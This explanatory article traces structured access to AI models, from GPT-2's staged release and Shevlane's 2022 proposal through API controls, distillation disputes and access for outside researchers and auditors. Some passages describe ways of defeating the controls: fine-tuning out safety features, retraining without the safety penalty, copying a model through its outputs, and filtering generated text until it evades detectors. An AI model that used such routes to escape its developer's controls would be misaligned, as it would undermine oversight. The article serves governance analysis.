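# Structured access: Toby Shevlane's alternative to the open release of AI models

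## The dispute over publishing AI models, 2019 to 2021

Structured access is a way of releasing an AI model in which people use the model through an interface its developer controls, without receiving the model itself. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the approach in *Structured Access* (2022). The practice is slightly older and came out of an argument that began among AI researchers in 2019 about whether to publish language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another.

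A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights (or "parameters", whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples and takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. A developer can keep the file to itself. It can also put the file online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight even if the code and training data stay secret, but it cannot recall the copies people have made. A third option is to keep the file on its own computers and offer an API (application programming interface), through which other people's software sends in text and gets text back. The developer can then monitor use, refuse some requests and cut users off.

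### GPT-2 in stages

The dispute became public on 14 February 2019, when the San Francisco lab OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages, that could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, given a few tries. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to deceive others cheaply and in bulk, through misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing emails. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the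 field time for discussion.

In May the lab named the plan "staged release". It would publish a family of models from small to large and look for harm after each step. The February model had 124 million parameters (OpenAI at first counted 117 million). A version with 355 million followed in May, partly on the grounds that many groups could already train a model as good. One with 774 million came out in August, and the full model in November.

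Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few research partners, whose work is probably the most solid result of those nine months. OpenAI reported in August that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Detection looked hard, since OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time and its own reached about 95%.

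When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak reassurance, because a developer can see little of what people do with a file they have downloaded, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The better argument for the release was that the full model seemed only a small step beyond the 774-million-parameter version. Readers in the Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version's.

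OpenAI itself chose which partners got early access to its models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice instead, so that auditors would not have to worry about losing access after an unflattering finding.

### Replication, and the case for helping defenders

Many researchers thought it was futile to withhold GPT-2. By the end of August 2019, two master's students at Brown University had trained and published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and pointed out that the two students had never worked on language models before. Their copy scored about the same as the original on most test sets. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the students also had to rebuild the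 dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that the rebuilt dataset was downloaded about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone. Training costs also kept falling. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes a recipe for retraining the smallest GPT-2 at about that price.

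The Brown students' replication of GPT-2 shows that withholding a model of that size delays others by months. It does not quite show that anyone could have done the same unaided, because the students adapted code that another university team had published, and Google donated the computing. Some of the delay also came from people choosing not to publish their models. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich announced a plan to publish a full-size version on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size, although more than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2.

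Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown pair, also argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The evidence for this came from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), whose code the students had borrowed. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they built Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 that wrote fake news articles, so that they could study how to detect them. They trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and many real ones, then tested how well each could tell the two apart. The best existing detectors reached 73% accuracy, compared with 92% for a detector made from Grover itself.

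The likely reason is that text generators usually avoid their least probable words. This leaves a statistical trace, which the model that generated the text is best able to locate. Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders will have little recourse if generators stay private.

The headline gap somewhat overstates Grover's advantage, because the detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters and its rivals had at most 355 million. At that smaller size, against text from the largest Grover, Grover's lead was smaller, with 79.5% accuracy to GPT-2's 70.1%. Another of the team's experiments arguably supports OpenAI's position. A detector trained on only a handful of articles from the attacker's own model did no better than chance, but adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%. Defenders can therefore benefit from a small model while the large one stays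 private.

The Grover team published the smaller versions of the model and sent the largest to more than 30 research groups, after checking each applicant. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the model was not yet good enough to do much damage, that a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger one, and that research on defences needs the weights. Zellers also considered letting researchers probe the model through an interface without seeing the weights, but rejected the idea, arguing that such an interface would either fail to stop malicious users or get in the way of the people building defences. Zellers was also unhappy with the vetting, which took a lot of time and followed rules that the team had made up alone.

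### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI spoke of "responsible disclosure", the practice of reporting a software flaw to the vendor before the public. Its critics replied with the field's maxim that secrecy makes for poor security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether either idea applies to AI. They weighed how much a given publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

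The analysis of attackers starts with "counterfactual possession", which is whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from other attackers. If so, publication adds little harm. The next factor is the attacker's ability to absorb and apply what is published. A paper that few criminals could follow is less dangerous than a finished tool, and some results are useless without a lot of money or further expertise. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it.

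The same two tests apply to defenders, since a warning does little for people who already know of the danger. But disclosure also helps defenders only if someone then works on a solution, a solution exists (for some attacks, none does), and it reaches everyone who needs it. Spreading a solution is easy if one company can change one website and hard if millions of people must change their locks or their habits. The larger the potential harm, the more these factors matter, whether they favor attackers or defenders.

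Publication makes the most difference to people of middling capability, because very capable actors would have made the discovery themselves and the least capable cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps experts who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train the model, which for GPT-2 meant anyone without tens of thousands of dollars or a cloud provider willing to help.

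Attackers have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own, because such flaws are plentiful and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. A programmer who learns of the flaw can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users' machines. Once the vendor has had time to prepare, publishing the flaw helps defenders more than attackers.

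In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on a phone call. They exploited the habit of treating a familiar voice as proof of identity, and nobody can patch that habit as they would patch software. People rely on it every day and would be worse off without it. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms about ordinary conversations. In this case, publishing an advance in speech generation gives attackers a working method that defenders can do rather little to counter.

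Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI will often look like the second case, because AI systems imitate people and so tend to exploit social arrangements. They grant that publishing a generator can help with detection, as it did with Grover, but note that an attacker can run its output through the detector and keep only what passes. The Grover team had tried this and found the surviving articles harder to catch, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

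That claim concerns only security, and mainly deliberate misuse. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and outsiders' ability to monitor the labs, any of which could justify publishing a result that on balance helps attackers. The framework also contains no measurements. It is a set of questions for a developer to ask about a model, and two reasonable people could answer them differently.

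Their most contestable step is to exclude from the decision the excuses that somebody else will publish the same thing soon or that a paper adds little to what is already available (close to what later writers call marginal risk). They say a researcher should instead ask which choice would be best if the whole field made it. This is a strong objection to the Brown students, who justified their release partly by saying that others could do the same, because if every team reasoned that way, every team would publish. But a lab that holds back while its rivals publish gives up the benefits of openness and prevents very little harm, so the rule works for that lab only if enough of the others follow it.

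### GPT-3 behind an API

Most of the options that Shevlane and Dafoe compared were degrees of disclosure, which varied in what was shared (the idea, the code or the weights) and whether it went to a few people or to everyone. By Shevlane's later definition, GPT-2's staged release was not structured access, because at every stage the public got a file it could alter. For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI instead launched an API on 11 June 2020 and did not release the weights. People who could never have trained such a model could now use it, but only on OpenAI's computers and under its terms.

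OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the model. The first was money to pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used them. The third was misuse, because a developer can adjust access to an API when harmful applications turn up but cannot do so with a published model. Only the third is a safety argument. Because all three reasons supported the same decision, the launch is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would have given up for safety if its commercial interest had favored open release.

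At first, OpenAI vetted users individually. A July 2020 copy of its launch page, *OpenAI API* (2020), describes a private beta for these users and lists uses for which the company would end access, including harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faked grassroots campaigns). By September OpenAI had added a mandatory review before any application could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky the application was and what the developer planned to do about misuse. They were warier of open-ended products, which let a user generate large amounts of text from any prompt, than of products with a narrow topic, a length limit or a person checking the output. According to Packt's *Going live*, a guide for developers, an application counted as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues, and a developer who launched one without approval could lose the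 API key.

Outside researchers had a harder time getting access, much as Zellers had feared. By September 2020, OpenAI's academic access programme had tens of thousands of applicants for a very limited number of places, and it gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Commercial developers later got easier terms. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, they no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from November. OpenAI would instead monitor products for violations once they were in use, partly by automated means.

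## Shevlane's 2022 proposal and the objection about power

By 2022 AI developers were dealing with misuse in two largely separate ways. Some worked on making models safer to use, while others debated "publication norms", meaning which research results to publish and when. Shevlane argued that the two belong together, because a safe model is of little use if its developer releases it in a form that lets other people remove the safety features. He wanted developers to ask how to structure access to the technology, not only what information to share.

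Shevlane was responding to secrecy as well as to open release. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, he noted that labs had not shared many of the previous year's most capable models at all, so outsiders could neither study nor benefit from them. An API gives outsiders more access than withholding a model does.

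### Information and tool

A model's weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which can finish an essay or sort social media posts by political category when run on a suitable computer. Publishing the weights gives people both. An interface lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Some laboratories already sell DNA in a similar way. They keep the printer, print sequences to order, and screen the orders for anything that might go into a bioweapon.

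The separation is not complete, because people learn a little about a system by using it. Someone who had never seen a car would learn something about cars by driving one. Likewise, GPT-3's users could tell that it continued a passage rather than filling in gaps in the middle. They also learned that such a model was possible, which is useful for a rival to know.

The older alternative is selective disclosure, which means publishing some parts of a result and withholding others. It works for facts. For example, a hospital can share one detail of a patient's record and keep the rest private. Shevlane thinks it fails for "how to" knowledge, such as a weapon's blueprint or a program's code, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for any purpose, including harmful ones.

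Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute online could get every kind of reply, including the offensive ones, while everyone else got none. Shevlane accepts that people determined enough to look for a substitute might be more responsible on average, but withholding code is a very imprecise way to control a chatbot.

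Selective disclosure also cannot be undone, which matters because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and may change as other tools appear. The GovAI summary connects this to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that a technology's effects become apparent only once they are irreversible. Recipients can also pass information on. The Grover team could do little to stop the groups it had vetted from sharing the file, whereas an API operator can require every user to log in.

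Shevlane classes GPT-2's staged release as selective disclosure, partly because people could alter the published files. Another reason is that the small versions OpenAI published first were worse at everything, so withholding the large one to prevent a particular use also limited harmless writing.

The claim that no partial disclosure works is slightly too strong. As Shevlane and Dafoe had argued, the choice between publishing an idea, code or weights affects who benefits. Selective disclosure can therefore sort people by skill and money, but not by intention, which matters more for preventing misuse.

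### Use controls, and the controls that protect them

Shevlane divides structured access into two sets of controls. The first, use controls, governs who may use a system, for what purposes and how. A developer can build these controls into the software or into the procedure for getting access. To stop people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, the developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Google combined both approaches in a cloud service for recognising faces, which works only on a particular set of celebrities, and Google limits who can use it.

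Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. Even if a developer trains a model carefully, publishing its weights, code and data lets a user train it further until it has an ability the developer left out. A user with enough computing power can also rerun the original training on different data, or without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Vetting fails too, because another group can rebuild the system and offer it to people the developer rejected.

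The use controls last only as long as the other set of controls works. At a minimum, the developer has to keep the weights and training code private and protect its servers against theft. Shevlane leaves aside legal tools such as licences that forbid certain uses, though he says developers could add them.

### Local copies and cloud services

In principle a developer can apply both sets of controls to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle" and treats a cloud service, such as GPT-3's API, as the standard form of structured access.

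| Control | Copy on the user's computer | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features in the software | Possible, but the user can try to remove them | Possible, and out of the user's reach |
| Choice of users | Made before the copy goes out; a licence key can expire | Enforced at login, with different access for different users |
| Rules about purpose | The developer cannot see whether users obey | The developer can monitor use and cut people off |
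| Later changes to the rules | Difficult | Possible at any time |
| Protection against alteration | Technical barriers around the file | The user has no file; the developer can vet proposed changes and make them itself |
| Protection against copying | Concealment or encryption of the model | Security against theft, and limits on queries |

Shevlane describes three technical barriers for local copies, all from the research literature. With DeepObfuscation, the developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and distributes only that model. This hides the original's structure, and the simpler model is harder to fine-tune. MimosaNet adds weights that don't affect the model's performance until someone alters them, which changes performance drastically. With encryption, the developer trains the model to perform well only when it receives a secret key, which can be stored in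 protected hardware. The encrypted weights also resist fine-tuning.

Shevlane presents these as promising ideas and gives no results on how well they resist a determined attacker. He mainly has in mind products that need a local copy, such as self-driving cars, which cannot rely on an internet connection.

A cloud service gives the developer many more ways to use procedures. OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Its documentation suggested that a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably be acceptable.

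Shevlane shows how somebody could build a service that answers only mathematics questions without retraining GPT-3. The application keeps a short template of sample questions and answers. The first two are mathematics questions with correct answers. The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and its answer is an apology explaining that the service handles only mathematics. The application adds the user's question to the end of the template and sends the whole text to GPT-3, which continues the pattern. If this works, GPT-3 answers a question about triangles and declines one about politics.

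The template doesn't guarantee this, and Shevlane writes only of a "hope" that the model will generalize from the examples. But the case is a good illustration because no single safeguard has to be reliable. OpenAI had approved the application for a narrow purpose and could see the text coming through the API, so it could notice if the developer later loosened the template. The person asking the questions had access to neither the template nor the model.

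Structured access requires somebody to run the servers and monitor the traffic, which many university labs cannot afford. Users also lose the freedom to inspect and modify a model directly, although Shevlane hoped that supervised fine-tuning and inspection through the interface would restore some of that freedom.

### Copying a model from its outputs

Users of a cloud service still see the model's outputs and can train another model on them. Shevlane called this "model stealing" and suggested quotas on queries as one defence. The more common name today is distillation, an ordinary technique that labs also use to make smaller versions of their own models. The original developer's use controls do not apply to a copy made from outputs. If the copy's maker then publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model, nobody can restrict its use through an interface.

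In 2026 this became a dispute between governments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account. An organisation with thousands of accounts can get around a per-account quota, and a quota low enough to matter would get in the way of ordinary paying customers.

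On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the companies had been copying from American models since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their main advice was to detect suspicious use and share information between companies. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

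Beijing rejected all of this. The foreign ministry told the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", the Associated Press reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) for the state-run Global Times. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers outside the Chinese government also complained that there was no evidence for the claims about that model. In an industry letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) and other companies urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation.

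The American agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself, so the disagreement is about whether these companies did it on a large scale and against the providers' terms. The case against them is probably broadly right, but some of its details are doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI are accusing their competitors, and the agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025, though it came out in September 2025. Better evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They make it hard to deny that the copying happens, but how much of any model's ability is due to it is much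 less clear.

Stricter controls may be having some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, along with new US rules on the use of overseas data centres, are delaying Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a similar account, citing unnamed sources. The two measures came at about the same time, so nobody can yet tell how much of the delay is due to the blocks. Shevlane was right to list copying from outputs as a threat, but the defence he named is weak against a well-funded company.

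### Who decides on access

Shevlane himself raises the obvious objection to structured access, which is that it centralizes power. The developer decides who may use a powerful technology and for what, is accountable to no one in particular, and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Shevlane replies in part that open release does not distribute this power either. He borrows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between the freedom to do something oneself and a power over what others may do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but has no say in how anybody else uses it. Open release "democratizes" AI in the sense that many people can use it, but it makes it harder for people to decide together how to design and use AI, because no decision they reach can bind those who already have the file.

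The history of software gives this reply some support. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open source set out to free computer users and ended up freeing developers.

The distinction is much less persuasive to people who live under a hostile government. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI, made their case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in November 2026. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends those plans to a company. The company can read them, a spy or a rogue employee can steal them, and a government can ask for them. Commercial services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. A downloaded model avoids all these problems.

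Collective decision-making about AI would do little to help a dissident in this position, because the government there would make the decisions. The monitoring that lets a developer enforce its rules also puts the dissident in danger. Shevlane says that developers can monitor use in ways that preserve privacy, but he lists user privacy among the unresolved questions.

Shevlane's reply does not address immunity, another category in Hohfeld's scheme, which means protection from someone else's power to change one's position. Someone with a copy of the weights has this protection, at least in practice, but an API customer does not, because the provider can alter the terms or close the account. Shevlane counts the developer's ability to withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful as an advantage of structured access, but that ability is also a standing risk for the customer. In Tech Policy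 Press's *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, questions what the ability to revoke access achieves.

The digital rights group Access Now made a related argument on behalf of whole countries in its *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July. It said that people need agency even more than access, and asked for a balance between "necessary safeguards" and "meaningful openness" so that countries outside the leading AI powers can build their own expertise instead of depending on others'. An API does little for that aim if its users never learn how to build or alter a model. But this balance doesn't require the release of every model, and Shevlane could accept most of what Access Now asked for.

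He also doubts that wide availability helps the weak. When handcuffs become common, police officers benefit because they have the legal authority to make arrests. Likewise, the people who benefit most from many AI systems already have authority, data or money. An employee, for example, cannot put the boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane adds that a developer who controls access could refuse it to governments that want AI for political repression.

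His critics accept part of this. Access Now warns in its statement that AI tools are "supercharging surveillance", and Gladstein says much the same about authoritarian states, especially China. Some writers who distrust the big AI companies also doubt that openness would weaken them. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* examines the data, labour and computing behind AI and finds that openness alone does not make power less concentrated. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Meredith Whittaker says that open-source AI does not do what its boosters claim. Even Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants that activists need.

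But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes two counter-examples: farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal, and a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. Neither group is powerful, and Mozilla says neither could have rented what it needed. These models are hardly the dangerous ones that Shevlane wanted to restrict. The broadcaster also uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, so it combines open technology with some collective control.

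The handcuffs argument has another weakness. In their paper, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, and the same question applies here. A large state that wants AI for surveillance can train a model or buy one, so restricting access may barely hinder it, while activists have few other options. The restriction would matter more to a small police force or a private employer. Whether open release favors the powerful therefore depends on the model and on who else could have built it, and Shevlane admits that there is "no simple relationship" between wider availability and more equal power.

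Shevlane's most constructive answer is to take decisions about access away from the developer. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set the rules, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also proposes a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code. This central service would host models from many developers, employ experts to decide who should be able to do what with each one, and check that users comply. It would also help university labs that cannot afford to run their own API.

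When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI decided which uses of GPT-3 to allow, and the GovAI summary suggested handing those decisions to a neutral third party. Developers still make most of them. Anthropic's complaint about distillation, for example, refers to terms of service and regional restrictions that Anthropic wrote. The market has also become concentrated. Three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through APIs in their working products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a company that builds open models. The US government has become involved, but in the distillation dispute it is helping American companies enforce their own rules against foreign competitors, which does not give users a say in those rules.

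The objection about power is therefore stronger against structured access as companies practise it than against the arrangement Shevlane proposed. It still applies to a neutral host, which would hold the same power over many models at once and would have to stay independent of the companies whose models it hosted. Shevlane's other template for the service was Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. Gladstein reports that the chipmaker Nvidia now owns Hugging Face.

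## Degrees of release and access for outside researchers, 2023 to 2026

Shevlane presented the API as a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Developers soon had several such options, and Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, arranged them on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company could use, such as Google's PaLM at the time. It then moves through staged release (GPT-2), use through the developer's own website or app (the image generator Midjourney), an API (GPT-3), downloadable weights (Meta's OPT) and full openness (BLOOM, built by a large group of volunteer researchers). Each step towards openness gives outsiders more to examine and leaves the developer with less control over misuse.

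The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divided the range a little differently. It had no level for staged release, which is a way of moving along the range over time. It also separated APIs that let customers fine-tune a model from those that don't. The table lists its seven levels, with a well-known model for each.

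| Step | What outsiders can do | Example | Structured access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo | No, because there is no access |
| Hosted access | Use the model in the developer's own app | Midjourney | Yes |
| API access | Connect their own software to the model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train a private version on the provider's servers | GPT-4o | Yes, if the provider vets the training |
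| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | DeepSeek-R1 | No |
| Weights, code and data under a restrictive licence | Also study how the developer made the model | BLOOM | No |
| Fully open | The same, for almost any purpose | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | No |

Fine-tuning through an API is a borderline case of structured access, because the customer changes how the model behaves. It still fits Shevlane's definition as long as the developer keeps the weights and vets the training. A licence that forbids certain uses, such as BLOOM's, doesn't fit, because the developer cannot see whether anyone obeys it.

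A model's place on the scale shows what people are allowed to do with it, which can differ a lot from what they are able to do. Solaiman and colleagues made this point in *Beyond Release* (2025), which asks whether people have the computing power and technical skill to use what a developer has released. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A small university lab may get more use out of a closed model's API than out of weights it cannot run, if the API allows the lab's kind of work.

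### What researchers need from an interface

In 2022, Shevlane suggested that developers offer researchers a better interface instead of the model's weights. Researchers could use it to run interpretability tests remotely. These tests examine what happens inside a model as it turns an input into an output, and they normally require the weights. He also suggested offering checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and special logins that would give researchers more freedom than ordinary customers.

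The following year Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out how much access safety research needs. They distinguished five kinds:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting the outputs
- fine-tuning
- inspecting the model's internals
- modifying the internals, for instance by setting one part to zero to see what changes
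- background information and materials, such as the training data, checkpoints or related models of other sizes

They then read 66 safety papers and recorded how each team had reached the models it studied.

| Research area | Papers | Model built in-house | API only | Openly available model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
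| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (coping with attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In Bucknall and Trager's sample, no interpretability paper relied on an API alone, while a third of the evaluation papers did. The interpretability result is unsurprising, because most of this work required access to a model's internals, which commercial APIs did not provide. The sample leans towards work on in-house models, because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI companies and research groups and then added papers that cited them.

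The 12 interviews are better evidence of what researchers were losing. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said that access often decided whether a project happened. Several wanted to study abilities that appeared only in the largest models. One gave the example of telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words, then using *x* and *y* in the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 could do this easily, but large downloadable models struggled, so there was little point in examining their internals to learn how the ability worked.

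Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were studying. This lack of information had already caused at least one error. A researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had never had that training.

People who evaluate models were more satisfied with their access. They could do a lot by sending prompts and reading the answers, although getting statistically significant results was expensive. Some expected this kind of testing to become inadequate as models grew more capable.

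Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer a "research API". Researchers would know which model they were using, how large it was and how the developer had trained it. They could see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, fine-tune models, and use sets of related models that differ in size or training. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat experiments. Trusted researchers would get the more sensitive kinds of access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

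This would have helped most of the people they interviewed, but the core features do not include inspecting or modifying a model's internals, which is what interpretability researchers need most. The interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever allow this. One thought researchers could map where a model does a particular computation without seeing the numbers. Another thought any such tool would reveal much of the model's design. Shevlane's idea of remote interpretability tests was still unproven in 2023, and outside interpretability researchers needed a model they could download.

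### How much an auditor has to see

An auditor judging whether a particular model is safe needs access to that model, while other researchers can often switch to a different one. Casper and colleagues addressed the auditor's problem in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets the auditor see and change the model's internals, including by fine-tuning. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

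Casper and colleagues argue that because nobody can test a model on every input, one that passes ten thousand tests may still fail the next. An auditor with black-box access has to guess where to look for failures. White-box access lets the auditor calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results, because these show where problems are likely.

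I think of no serious dispute that more access finds more faults.

If only the auditor can fine-tune a model, a harmful ability that appears only after fine-tuning is no immediate danger to the public. It becomes one if the developer later offers fine-tuning to customers or if somebody steals the weights. White-box results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what users will do.

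Developers have reasons to limit access. Bucknall and Trager noted that even a model's size can be sensitive, because it gives rivals a target. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that a model's word probabilities can reveal parts of its design. A malicious evaluator could use a version that never refuses to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them.

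Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that companies can guard against them as other industries do, with temporary accounts, activity logs, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms. Companies can also offer some white-box tools through an API without handing over the weights, which is close to what Shevlane had in mind. Some of the more ambitious technology isn't ready. For example, secure enclaves, protected hardware that would let an evaluator test a model without seeing it, still require everyone involved to be online at once.

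The same paper proposes a common vocabulary for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. A common vocabulary was needed because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that access involves. The Code does say that "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each.

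| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

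The matching is the paper's own interpretation, and regulators need not accept it. Under that interpretation, a company could meet the Code, at least for a low-risk model, by providing the kind of access that Stephen Casper and colleagues had called insufficient. Casper is an author of both papers. The two positions are compatible if AL1 describes what companies commonly do now and riskier models call for more, but a company could easily treat AL1, the lowest level, as all it has to provide.

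Black-box access can still go well beyond what a customer gets. A developer can give evaluators a version of the model without refusals, switch off its safety filters and show them its written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model cannot do something or is declining to. Deeper access is of limited use to evaluators who have no time to design tests for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

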